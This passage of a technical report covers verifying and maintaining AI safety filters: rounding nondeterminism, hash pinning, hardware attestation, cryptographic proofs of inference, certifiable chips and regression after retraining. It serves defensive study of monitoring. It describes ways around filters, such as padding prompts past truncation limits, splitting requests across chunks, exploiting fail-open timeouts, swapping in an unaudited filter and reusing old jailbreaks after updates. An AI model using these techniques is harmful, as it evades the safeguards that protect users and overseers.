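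The main drawback of converting a model to integers is lost accuracy. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) converted the language model Qwen2.5-32B entirely to integers, and its most likely next token matched the bf16 version's at only 86.3% of positions. Two integer versions of Qwen3 models nevertheless scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. An operator who converts a filter to integers should recalibrate and retest it as a new filter.

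Another remedy is to keep the order of operations the same for every batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism* reports that this slows matrix multiplication by about 20%, while Kasa and colleagues measured 30% to 50% more delay with large batches and almost no added delay with single texts. According to Szász and colleagues, a verifier's bounds are sound for the deployed network if the verifier follows the same order, number format and rounding rules. But a new processor or software library may change those details and invalidate the proof. Using a more precise number format is simpler, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that this only makes differences rarer.

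Operators can also leave a safety margin. If rounding changes a raw score by at most 0.05, a proof that the ideal score is at least 0.05 above the threshold also proves that the deployed filter blocks the item. Fewer regions will pass this stricter check, and an operator who lowers the threshold to compensate will block more harmless items. The bound on rounding error is difficult to find. *TAO* (2025) calculates bounds for single operations but calls it impractical to carry them through a whole deep network. The largest change seen in tests is only an estimate of the bound.

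Recomputing only borderline cases in a fixed reference setting applies the same idea with less compute. Kasa and colleagues caught all 44 changed labels in a held-out test by recomputing 22% of the inputs. If the 44 cases were independent, that result would still be consistent with missing up to 6.6% of such changes.

### Faults in the surrounding program

A filter can compute every score correctly and still fail because of the program around it. BERT models, for example, read at most 512 tokens, so the program has to cut or split longer texts. Suppose it keeps only the first 512 tokens, and the test prompts are about 50 tokens long, so the test never triggers the cut. An attacker can then get a harmful request past the filter every time by putting 600 tokens of harmless text before it, even if the filter scored perfectly on the test.

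If a filter reads text in separate pieces of 500 tokens, a dangerous request that crosses a boundary may look harmless in both halves. Starting a new piece every 400 tokens makes the pieces overlap, so any passage of up to 100 tokens appears whole in at least one of them. The filter then has to read about 25% more text, and a request scattered over several pages could still get through.

A filter tested on finished answers can also fail when the service shows partial ones. Suppose the filter catches 99% of dangerous answers in testing, but the live service shows each answer as the model writes it and runs the filter after every 100 tokens. A dangerous answer of 80 tokens would be on the user's screen before the first check. The programming error in Anthropic's 2025 red-team exercise was a milder fault of this kind, since it let some text through after the classifier had raised an alarm.

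Filters also have to be fast. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) sets a target of 90% of calls to the guardrail finishing within 100 milliseconds. If the program calling the filter gave up after 100 milliseconds and let the text through, a filter that just met this target would leave 10% of traffic unchecked. A miss rate of 1% in testing would become 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.9%, in use. Attackers could raise this rate by sending long prompts that take more time to read.

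The operator faces the same choice when the filter crashes. If the filter is down 1% of the time and the program passes everything while it is down, a miss rate of 1% roughly doubles. If the program blocks everything instead, the over-block rate rises by about one percentage point, which is 20 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's latest published filter flagged. Operators therefore have a commercial reason to let text through, and auditors should switch off the filter in a test copy to see which the program does. When the filter checks commands to a machine, blocking can also be dangerous, because a program that repeats the last approved command when its filter crashes could drive the car into the wall.

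The program may also add its own text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) measures how often a guardrail changes its verdict when the program attaches retrieved documents that don't affect whether the exchange is safe. A test on bare prompts would miss these changes. Testers should send their examples through the same interface as users, and include some that are very long or slow to process.

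### Hashes, logs and comparisons

Once an auditor has tested a filter, outsiders need a way to know that the operator still uses it. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short number called a digest. Changing a single weight changes the digest, and finding two files with the same digest is infeasible. An auditor can publish the digest of the tested file, and the operator's program can reject any file with a different digest. This check adds very little computation. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) calls it digest pinning.

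The digest has to cover the filter's threshold, any written policy, and the rules for cutting and splitting text, as well as the weights. *BanglaVeilGuard*'s two thresholds, for example, give different filters with the same weights. Dhekne (2026) points out in *Modelstamp* that a model file can stay identical while the software that runs it changes. Dhekne's tool therefore records the versions of selected software packages with the digest, and compares both before loading the model.

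A file can also change after it is checked. *Cold-Start Model Delivery* describes a system that checks the file once, at start-up, and then leaves it on storage where another program could alter it. A digital signature is weaker evidence than a pinned digest because it shows who released a file but not that it is the right one. Someone who controls the storage could supply an older version that has a valid signature and a known flaw.

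An operator can also keep a signed log of each verdict and the digest of the filter that gave it. If every entry includes a digest of the previous entry, nobody can change an old entry without changing all the entries after it. But an operator who runs a different filter can sign false entries from the start.

Customers can run one kind of check without the operator's help. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes model equality testing, which compares samples from a service with samples from the reference model. Across a range of alterations, the test's median chance of detection was 77.4% with about ten samples per prompt. The same idea works for a filter if the tester has a copy of the audited version. If a substitute gives a different verdict on 1% of prompts, 300 random prompts have a 95% chance of revealing at least one difference. The tester should ignore borderline prompts, where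 rounding could explain a difference. An operator who recognises the test can still send the test prompts to the audited filter and all other prompts to the substitute.

### Attestation

Attestation takes the operator's word out of the process by having the hardware report what is running. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes how this works in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even its operator can't read:

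1. The chip's maker puts a secret key in the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. As the protected environment starts, the hardware records the digest of each program it loads.
3. An outsider sends a random number, and the hardware signs it together with the digests. The random number prevents the operator from sending an old report.
4. The outsider checks the signature and the maker's certificate, and compares the digests with those of the audited version.

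*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies hardware attestation to filters. The developer's private agent runs inside a public program that contains the guardrail, and the hardware signs a digest of each input and response. Users can then confirm that a response went through the guardrail without seeing how the agent works. This requires a new attestation for every input. *KNOX* (2026) avoids that by having the hardware certify a signing key once, at start-up, after which each record needs only an ordinary signature. KNOX also checks the digests of the weights for the agent's models and for the model that judges the agent's actions.

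Gloria Z reports that Apple, Google and WhatsApp already run AI services in such environments, mainly to protect users' privacy. Anthropic has described its own plans for them as early research. Attestation takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof, which Gloria Z says slows a model by several orders of magnitude.

The signed report may leave out something important. In its audit of WhatsApp's design, the security company Trail of Bits stressed settings that could change the program's behaviour without changing the recorded digests. The outsider also has to trust the chip's maker, since anyone with its certification keys could produce false reports. People with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its secrets. An operator can also attest to one copy that includes the filter and run another without it on the same machine. An app can protect its user from this by refusing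 to connect to anything but the attested copy, but a regulator can't rely on that to know that all traffic goes through the filter.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof of inference requires no trust in the hardware. The operator publishes a commitment, a kind of digest that fixes the model's weights. For an input x, the operator then supplies the output y and a proof that running the committed model on x gives y. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

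Solberg's system proves Qwen2.5-32B's computation on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Across the models tested, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation and costs about 6.4 cents per request of 4,096 tokens. A service with a million such requests a day would pay $64,000 a day to prove all of them. Proofs for a smaller filter should cost less. The operator could also commit to every verdict and then prove a random 1% of them for $640. If the operator had used another filter on 100 of the million requests, this sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If it had done so on 1,000 requests, the sample would almost certainly include one.

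These proofs suit models whose weights are public, because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights. *Maverick* (2026) reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt and about 21 seconds to check the proof. One token is enough for a guardrail that answers "safe" or "unsafe", but FlashProve's standard proof only shows which token was most likely, so a filter with an adjustable threshold would need a proof about the probability. *VRMaaS* (2026) similarly proves the scores of reward models, which grade a language model's answers, and ties each score to registered weights.

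Sable and FlashProve prove inference for an integer version of the model, so the operator has to use that version as the filter. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, claims to prove ordinary bf16 inference, but one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and part of the argument that the method hides the weights is unfinished. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check only random parts of a recorded run to save computation, so a dishonest operator may escape detection on a single request.

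Even the strongest of these proofs only shows that certain weights turned a certain input into a certain output. The program may have cut the text before passing it to the filter, or ignored the filter's output. If the filter misses half of all dangerous requests, the operator can still produce a valid proof for each miss.

### Monitors tied to a particular model

*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) combines these methods with formal verification of the monitor's security checks. The hardware attests to the monitor together with the input, the operations that ran and the output. This can show that a service used the model it was supposed to use, but not whether the output is dangerous.

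*ServeGuard* (2026) ties a monitor to one model's digest. An adapter, a small set of weights that people add to a public model to change its behaviour, could contain a trigger that the operator's monitor can't detect. To prevent this, ServeGuard builds the monitor as a matrix M from the model's own weights and requires the adapter to have the form BCM, so that it changes an activation x by BCMx. If the monitor detects nothing, Mx is zero, so the adapter doesn't change the activation.

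Rounding may keep the change from being exactly zero, so a signed manifest gives a limit on its size. The manifest also lists the number format, the rounding rules, and the digests of the model and the monitor. Because the construction always gives the same result, anyone with the public model can rebuild the monitor and compare digests. If the operator updates the model, its digest no longer matches the one in the manifest, which shows that the monitor needs rebuilding. A probe has no such safeguard unless the operator adds one. ServeGuard's result doesn't show that the monitor can distinguish dangerous activations from harmless ones.

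Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested a formally checked monitor for AI agents. Before an agent changes any files, the proof checker Lean must confirm that the action meets a list of written conditions. The monitor blocked 67% of deliberately inserted unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, and it blocked no legitimate deletions. The other 33% of unsafe actions got through because the written conditions didn't cover them.

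## Purpose-built and general-purpose hardware

Every check on a running filter assumes that the chip carries out its instructions correctly. A filter for a moving machine also has to respond in time. A purpose-built chip does one job, so there is less to examine, but few people use it and changing it can be expensive. A general-purpose chip runs whatever software people load, so a filter is easy to update, but an auditor has to consider much more than the filter.

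### What aviation rules require

Aviation authorities use DO-254, published in 2000, for the design of electronic hardware in aircraft, and DO-178C, from 2011, for software. Both require more evidence when a failure would be more dangerous. A company seeking approval writes down requirements, traces each one through the design to a test, and shows its records to the authority. For the most critical software, people other than the programmer must do much of the checking, and tests must exercise every decision in the code.

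Testing every decision in a neural network's code reveals little about the network, because the code is short and a handful of inputs may cover it without showing whether the weights are any good.

*Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures* (Lesage, Boniol and colleagues, 2024) applies two newer documents from the European and American authorities to chips that combine ordinary processor cores with accelerators. Under one of them, AMC 20-152A, a company that designs its own chip has to verify the design, while a company that buys one has to identify the functions it uses, switch off the others and stay within the manufacturer's specification, which may be incomplete or wrong.

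The other document, AMC 20-193, covers processors with several cores. The company has to find every way programs running at the same time could delay or disturb one another. If it can't show that the hardware keeps them apart, it has to test all the software together in its final configuration. Updating one program may then require repeating the tests for all of them.

### Four kinds of chip

A fixed-function chip has circuits that nobody can change after manufacture. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure by loading a file. A simple, predictable processor runs ordinary programs but leaves out features that make timing hard to analyse. A commercial GPU has hundreds or thousands of small cores and relies on the vendor's driver and libraries.

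| | Design visibility | Timing | Numerical behaviour | Cost of change | Supplier dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-function chip | Full for the designer; outsiders need the design files | Predictable if it has its own memory | Fixed by the circuits | New circuits take years; new weights are easy only if they are in rewritable memory | Depends on the factory |
| FPGA | The loaded design is open to inspection; the underlying chip and design tools may not be | Predictable if it has its own memory | The designer chooses the number format and order of operations | A new file, then new checks of the changed circuits and their timing | Depends on the chip and tool vendor |
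| Simple predictable processor | Full if the design is open | Engineers can calculate a bound | Set by the program and compiler | A new program and a new timing analysis | Low if several companies can make it |
| Commercial GPU | Limited, with closed hardware and some closed software | Fast on average but hard to bound | May vary with the library, batch size and GPU model | Easy to update, but each update may invalidate earlier checks | One vendor often supplies the chip, driver and libraries |

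The filter's developer or an outside auditor can do most of the examination for the first three. For a GPU, much of it can be done only by the vendor, so the operator has to rely on its own tests and the vendor's documents.

### Worst-case execution time

A program's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take on a given chip, for any input and any starting state of the hardware. Engineers rarely know it exactly, so they look for an upper bound. A safety proof for a moving machine depends on this bound, since an average doesn't limit how long the slowest run takes.

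Measurements alone don't give such a bound. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) used a network with only 769 parameters to balance a pendulum. The network ran under Linux on an ordinary processor and had to answer every 4 milliseconds. Over 10,000 measurements, the delay ranged from 0.29 to 3.98 milliseconds, so every answer was on time. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.03% of answers could still be late, which at 250 answers per second would be about one every 13 seconds.

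Shared caches and buses make the bound on the filter's running time much harder to calculate. A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data, and a bus carries data between parts of the chip. If a read takes 5 nanoseconds from the cache and 100 from main memory, a filter that makes 100,000 reads, one after another, spends 0.5 milliseconds on them when all the data are in the cache and 10 milliseconds when none are.

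- If the cache has the data for 99% of the reads, they take about 0.6 milliseconds in total.
- If another program keeps replacing the filter's data in the cache, they can take 10 milliseconds.
- If seven other components can also use the bus before each read, and each takes 100 nanoseconds, the total can reach 80 milliseconds.

An engineer who doesn't know how the chip shares its cache and bus can't rule out a run of 80 milliseconds, though perhaps no real run would ever take that long. The only safe bound is therefore more than 100 times the usual time.

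### Interference on shared accelerators

Lesage and colleagues examine this problem on NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Xavier, a chip for embedded systems. It has eight CPU cores and a GPU with 512 smaller cores in eight groups. The CPU and GPU share a memory controller, so a program on one can slow a program on the other. Outsiders can only guess how most commercial GPUs assign work to their cores.

One remedy is to let only one program use the GPU at a time. Engineers can then treat the whole GPU as a single source of memory traffic, without knowing which core does what. Exclusive use wastes capacity if the program doesn't need the entire GPU. Giving each program its own group of cores would waste less, but it relies on features that NVIDIA doesn't document, so it is hard to show that the chip is operating within its specification.

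The software also complicates timing analysis. NVIDIA's compiler builds on an open-source project, but the assembler that produces the final instructions is closed and may lose information that engineers need for the analysis. The neural network accelerator on another chip, NXP's i.MX 8M Plus, supports only some operations. The software may move the rest to the main processor, so part of a filter could run on hardware that nobody included in the timing analysis.

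NVIDIA also publishes an open accelerator design, NVDLA, which is much easier to examine. How it affects other programs still depends on how a manufacturer connects it. It may not disturb them at all if it has its own memory, but it competes with the processor for access if it is connected to the main memory. If it also has its own microcontroller, several of its parts may compete separately. An auditor therefore has to repeat some of the analysis for each product that contains it. Lesage and colleagues identify where interference could happen but don't measure how much it slows a program.

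### A processor with a timetable

A chip can avoid interference by letting only one component use the shared memory. Kirschner, Dudzik and Becker (2024) describe such a processor for neural networks in *Work-in-Progress*. It has 16 cores, each with one mebibyte of private memory. A separate management core copies data in and out at times the compiler fixed in advance. The compiler can fix these times because the networks perform the same operations in the same order whatever the input.

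Engineers can then add up the bounds for the separate steps. Suppose two cores each do part of a calculation, taking at most 3 and 5 milliseconds, and a final step needs both results. Each transfer takes at most 1 millisecond, and only one can happen at a time. The first core gets its data by 1 millisecond and finishes by 4. The second gets its data by 2 and finishes by 7. Its result takes at most 1 more millisecond to transfer, and the final step takes at most 2, so the whole calculation finishes within 10 milliseconds whatever the input.

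Kirschner and colleagues had built the main hardware components but were still working on the compiler, and they report no measurements. They designed the hardware for fairly small image networks. A guardrail classifier with eight billion parameters needs about 8 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, roughly 500 times the combined private memory of the 16 cores. Its weights would have to pass through the shared memory, so the classifier might run predictably but slowly.

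Most text filters don't need a strict bound on running time. If a filter takes two seconds instead of half a second, the service can hold back the answer until the filter finishes, and the delay only annoys the user.

### Inspectable accelerators for aircraft

FPGAs let engineers build a predictable accelerator without manufacturing a new chip. In *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference*, Geyer, Freitag and colleagues (2024) call an FPGA design a "white box" and consider this a clear advantage for certification. Engineers can choose how the circuits add, multiply and round, and an auditor can check those choices.

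The Airbus researchers' designs aren't fully transparent, though, because they are based on ready-made arithmetic circuits from AMD, which also makes the FPGA. An auditor would have to check that these circuits work as described and that AMD's tools correctly translate the design into the file that configures the chip.

The researchers compared number formats on ResNet18, a network that classifies photographs. They wanted the FPGA version to choose the same class as the original 32-bit network for every test image. The speeds in the table are estimated from how many arithmetic units would fit on the chip.

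| Format | Bits for the fraction | Same class as the original | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integers | not applicable | 85.8% | no estimate |
| Fixed point, rounding to nearest | 13 | 100% | 1,106 |
| Fixed point, dropping extra digits | 18 | 100% | 553 |
| Floating point, ordinary sum | 13 | 100% | 243 |
| Floating point, exact sum | 11 | 100% | 144 |

In this comparison, fixed-point arithmetic was more than four times as fast as floating point, and its results did not depend on the order of addition. Being able to inspect small details also proved useful, since dropping extra digits instead of rounding halved the estimated speed because the network needed five more bits to match the original.

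The 100% figures come from a sample of test images, so they don't prove that the two versions always agree. Geyer and colleagues tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on the difference between them, but the limit grew with each layer until it was useless.

An accelerator also needs a compiler to turn a network into instructions, and a compiler that nobody can follow is harder to approve under DO-178C. The Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA) is an open design for FPGAs that originally depended on a complex compiler called TVM. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) replaces TVM with a simpler compiler that saves the result of each step, so an auditor can trace a number from the original network to the accelerator's memory.

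They tested it on LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits. In simulation, the calculations took 6,358 clock cycles, or 9.8 microseconds at 650 MHz, not counting the time to load data and store results. The main matrix operations needed 2,972 cycles, close to the 2,942 they would need with no delays. A count this regular is useful for a timing bound, though a complete bound must also include memory transfers.

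The results matched the expected output bit for bit. This shows only that the compiler worked for this network and the inputs tested, although Faure-Gignoux and colleagues say it proves that the compilation is correct. They had to connect the network's layers by hand, and they leave formal verification of the accelerator to future work. The project is a good basis for a certifiable accelerator but has not yet produced one.

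### The case for commercial chips

A great advantage of commercial hardware is that its many users can expose rare faults. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided numbers incorrectly because a table in the chip had missing entries. Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years, although IBM thought it would happen far more often. Even at Intel's rate, a million users together would encounter it about 37 times a year, while a team using ten custom chips with the same flaw would encounter it once in 2,700 years on average.

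Users can only report faults they notice, and most people wouldn't notice a slightly wrong number. But a large vendor can pay specialists to look for faults, and it can fix many of them by updating the driver or firmware. A small team may struggle to do this for its own chip, especially after the original designers leave. VTA had this problem when the TVM project dropped it. Because the design was open, Faure-Gignoux and colleagues could take over the work, but they had to write a new compiler and extract the simulators from the old code.

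An update replaces software that people have checked with a version they haven't. If re-examining a driver takes six weeks and the vendor releases an update every month, the operator will always be running either an outdated driver or an unexamined one. For a text filter, rerunning automated tests after each update is usually a sensible compromise. An aircraft manufacturer has more reason to choose hardware that rarely needs updates.

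Wide use of a chip design can't reveal every defect in an individual chip. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues at Facebook traced missing files to one faulty processor core. The core computed the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156, with no error message, although it calculated 1.1^52 correctly. The program was using these calculations to work out file sizes, so it treated some files as empty.

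*Cores That Don't Count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google engineers found a few such cores per several thousand machines. If one machine in 1,000 has a faulty core, an operator that runs its filter on 100 machines has about a 10% chance of having at least one faulty machine. GPUs have silent errors too. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that silent errors caused six interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. That is about one interruption per 400 years of GPU time, not counting any silent errors that did not interrupt the training.

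These findings show that a popular processor can produce wrong results, but they aren't a reason to prefer custom chips, which also suffer from manufacturing defects and ageing. A small operator also has fewer machines to compare. On either kind of hardware, the operator can recompute a random 1% of verdicts on a different machine. If a core got one verdict in 1,000 wrong, this check would find a mismatch after about 100,000 verdicts on average. Safety-critical systems sometimes go further and run two cores in lockstep, where both perform the same calculation and the hardware compares the results.

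### A trusted domain on the same chip

With runtime assurance, the small checker can run on the same chip as the large component it monitors. Nesti and colleagues built such a system with a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated domains. In their pendulum system, the "rich" domain used three processor cores to run Linux and the neural network. The safe domain used one core to run a small real-time operating system, a simple controller and a monitor. Only the safe domain could read the sensors or drive the motor directly.

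The monitor calculates a number from the pendulum's state x, which consists of two angles and the speeds at which they change:

xᵀPx,

where P is a table of fixed weights. If the result is below 1, the simple controller should be able to recover the pendulum, so the network may stay in charge. If it reaches 1, the simple controller takes over until the number falls below 0.1. With only one angle θ, measured in degrees from vertical, the number might be θ²/100. The simple controller would then take over at 10 degrees and give control back at about 3 degrees. The gap between the two limits prevents constant switching.

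The monitor also checks that the network is still sending new answers, so it can handle a late answer without a bound on the network's execution time. The safe domain's own steps would take less than 13 microseconds in total, even if every step took its slowest measured time in the same cycle.

This arrangement reduces what people have to examine, but the evidence has gaps. The monitor checks the current state, not the predicted next one, so a very bad command could in principle move the pendulum beyond recovery before the monitor reacts. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this but say it never happened in their tests. They also checked the recoverable region by sampling, which can miss an unsafe state.

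In a second experiment, the same design controlled a rover in a corridor. The safe domain used laser distance measurements to limit the rover's speed near obstacles. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe domain triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In another test, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack, and the safe domain slowed the rover near the walls. That test checked the speed limits, but not whether an attacker could break out of the rich domain, because the researchers had built in a way to change the commands. Three of the seven researchers have ties to the company that makes the hypervisor.

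The rover's safe domain was no longer very small, because it needed two cores, a reduced version of Ubuntu Linux and the large robotics framework ROS2. Nesti and colleagues report that ROS2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly and that dividing the sensors between the domains complicated testing. Verifying the safe domain would require examining all this software and the hypervisor.

A learned filter may not fit in the safe domain. If it needs a GPU, it has to run in the rich domain with less trusted software. The safe domain can still brake if the filter's output is late or missing, and it can enforce simple limits such as a maximum speed, but it can't detect whether the filter has misclassified a pedestrian as a shadow.

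### Programmable guarantees in hardware

Another compromise is to put a protected processor beside a powerful chip and let people change the processor's rules later. Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose this for the chips that train and run large AI models, in *Part II* of a study for the British research agency ARIA. They want developers to be able to prove claims about how they use the chips, such as how much computation a training run took, without revealing the details of their models.

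The proposal has two main parts. A "guarantee processor" monitors the AI chip and checks its work against the rules. A secure enclosure either shows evidence of tampering or permanently disables the chip if someone tries to open it. In the strongest version, all data to and from the chip pass through the guarantee processor, so it doesn't have to rely on the chip's own reports. The processor's design would be open source, and it would accept a new rule only after enough of the named parties approved it.

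Building the processor into new AI chips would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Even if a manufacturer had started in April 2025, the changeover would last until at least the end of 2028. Adding a device to existing chips, perhaps by replacing the network card, would be quicker. Changing only the firmware would be quicker still, but auditors would find the firmware harder to verify on a closed chip. After any of these changes, new rules could be introduced without replacing the chips.

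This flexibility makes the guarantee processor harder to verify. If it could only ever apply one rule, auditors would check that rule and the circuits that run it. With a programmable processor, they also have to check each new rule, how the processor accepts updates, and whether a bad rule could damage the rest of the system.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that an update could change the conditions for accepting later updates. For example, if three of five parties must approve each new rule, three of them could approve an update that lowers the requirement to one. Any single party could then change the rules alone. Checking each update separately might not reveal this, because a later update approved by one party would be valid under the new requirement. The designers could prevent this by making the three-party requirement permanent, but changing it would then require new hardware.

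### What the seL4 proof cost

The operating system kernel seL4 gives an idea of how much work it takes to verify a flexible system. A kernel controls which programs can use which parts of a computer. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a proof that seL4's code does what its specification requires, whatever requests other programs make. Nesti and colleagues mention earlier work that used seL4 to separate trusted from untrusted software on unmanned aircraft.

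The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, which is tiny for an operating system. It took about 2.2 person-years to design and write, and the proof took 11 more. Another nine went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a similar kernel to take about six person-years. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct.

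The cost of later changes depended more on what they affected than on their size:

- One new function combined several existing ones. It took a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify.
- Support for interrupts and new ways of managing memory took several months to design and write, and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.
- A new way for programs to reply to one another changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it affected many other parts of the kernel.

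If effort grew in proportion to code size, verifying a million-line GPU driver at the original rate would take more than 1,200 person-years. The true figure could be higher, because a larger program has more interactions to consider, or lower with better tools. Because the effort would still be large, engineers prefer to isolate a driver instead of verifying it.

A kernel has to work with any program, but a safety filter's processor can be much less flexible. For example, the designers could allow updates to change only the filter's weights and threshold, within fixed limits on size. They could then prove once, for every permitted set of weights, that the processor finishes on time and never writes outside its own memory. After retraining, they would only have to recheck what the filter blocks.

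## Maintaining a filter: purpose-built classifiers and general models

Test results apply to one version of a filter, under one policy, on one kind of traffic. Retraining is the most obvious change that can make them outdated, but other changes can too, and each affects different evidence.

- New traffic can change the error rates even though the filter is the same. An attention probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 10% of cyberattack requests in short prompts and 88% in long ones.
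- A new policy leaves the scores alone but makes some of the test labels wrong. Testers have to relabel the affected items and recalculate the error rates.
- A new guarded model may write in a different style, so a text filter needs new tests on its answers. A probe needs new tests on everything, because the activations it reads have changed.
- Retraining changes the scores, so tests, proofs and red-team exercises all have to be repeated. The labelled test items are still useful if nobody trained on them.
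- A changed threshold requires new error rates, but testers can calculate them from the stored scores.

The direction of a threshold change also affects whether earlier safety results still hold. Suppose a verifier has proved that every input in some region scores at least 0.5. If the operator lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, the filter still blocks the whole region and every attack it blocked before, and only the over-block rate can get worse. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.6, the proof no longer shows that the filter blocks the region, and some attacks it used to block may succeed.

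### Why retraining breaks cases that used to work

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls an item a negative flip if the old model classifies it correctly and the new one doesn't. The negative flip rate is the fraction of tested items that are negative flips.

Suppose an old filter makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 test items and its replacement makes 400. The new filter might have corrected 300 of the old mistakes and made 200 new ones. The error rate then falls from 5% to 4%, but the negative flip rate is 2%.

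*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) notes that a new model can have a lower error rate than the old one and still fail on items the old one got right, even with the same training data. This happens because training lowers overall error without protecting particular items. An update can make a model less robust to attacks in the same way.

Adding a category can also cause flips. Suppose a filter gives a text a raw score of 3 for "weapons" and 1 for "harmless", so the right answer leads by 2. The developers then add a category for ordinary chemistry, and the text scores 2.8 there. The lead is now only 0.2, and a slight change in the weights could make the filter choose chemistry instead. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) proposes training the model to preserve the old leads, but notes that it may then learn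 the new categories less well. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) instead proposes blending the old and new weights.

Sandoval and Topcu measured flips in a real guardrail classifier, Llama Guard 3. They retrained it on 480 labelled items five times, using different random seeds, and tested each retrained version on 1,290 other items. Each time, between four and eight items went from right to wrong, and between three and eight went from wrong to right. The total number of correct verdicts changed by at most four, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have seen little change.

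Verdicts that flip after an update matter more in a safety filter than in most classifiers, because attackers keep their old jailbreaks. If an update reverses the verdicts on 1% of 1,000 known attacks that the filter used to block, ten of those attacks work again, and anyone with the list can find them in minutes.

### Finding the broken cases

A regression set is a fixed collection of items that every new version of the filter must classify correctly. It should include past attacks, harmless requests that users complained about, and examples of each rule in the policy. Developers should keep part of the set out of training.

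In side-by-side running, the new filter scores live traffic while the old one still makes the decisions, and reviewers read only the exchanges where the two disagree. Suppose the filters disagree on 2,000 of a million exchanges. Reviewers read those 2,000 and find five harmful exchanges that only the old filter flagged and eight that only the new one flagged. The new filter therefore missed three fewer harmful exchanges than the old one, although the number that both missed is still unknown. Comparing the filters this way requires much less reviewing than estimating each one's miss rate separately.

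The operator can also run both filters for a while and block whatever either one blocks. This still blocks every attack that the old filter caught, but the over-block rate may be as high as the sum of the two filters' rates.

In a staged release, the new filter first makes the decisions for a small share of users. This is a good way to find crashes, delays and a sudden rise in complaints, but it reveals few misses because harmful exchanges are rare. If 100 exchanges in a million are harmful, a release to 1% of that traffic will include about one of them. An attacker with many accounts could also try each one until they find an account assigned to the weaker filter.

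### Reusing an old proof

A verifier that has proved something about the old network may not have to start again for the new one. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses the way the old proof divided the problem into cases. The new network must have the same architecture, but its weights can differ.

The tiny network y = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) shows how this works. To prove that y is never negative for x between −1 and 1, the verifier had to split the region at x = 0. Suppose retraining changes the network to

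y = 1.05 − 1.02 ReLU(x) − 0.98 ReLU(−x).

Interval bounds on the whole region give a lowest value of −0.95, which is too low to complete the proof. If the verifier starts with the old split, the lowest value is 0.03 on the right half and 0.07 on the left, which completes it. Reusing the split is still sound because the verifier checks every case with the new weights. If the constant had stayed at 1, the same check would have found a counterexample at x = 1, where y is −0.02.

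Starting from the final cases saves only about half the work, even if no more splits are needed. A proof that ends with 1,000 cases also went through 999 intermediate ones, where the bounds were too loose, and this step skips only those. The method can save more by dropping splits that didn't help the first time.

*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) also reuses counterexamples. If the old network had one, the solver first looks for a new one with the same ReLUs switched on. According to the paper, many old results can't be reused when the change is large enough to alter the network's behavior.

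*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes other methods, which analyse the difference between two closely related networks. Suppose the old network's score is at least 0.3 above the threshold throughout a region. If a verifier proves that the new network's score is never more than 0.2 lower in that region, the new score must also be above the threshold there.

When the specification changes but the network doesn't, a solver can reuse the combinations of ReLU states it has already found to be impossible, as in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). A combination that is impossible throughout a region is also impossible in any part of that region.

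These methods are most useful for the small networks that control machines. A large text filter usually has no earlier proof to reuse.

### Correcting a classifier's verdicts

Retraining isn't the only way to make a filter follow a new policy. The probes that Sandoval and Topcu trained to predict a guardrail classifier's mistakes can do this without changing the classifier itself. They read its activations, so the operator needs access to its weights. The method has four steps:

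1. The operator labels examples according to its own policy. In the study, GPT-5-Nano did this.
2. One probe learns to recognise wrong "safe" verdicts, and another learns to recognise wrong "unsafe" ones.
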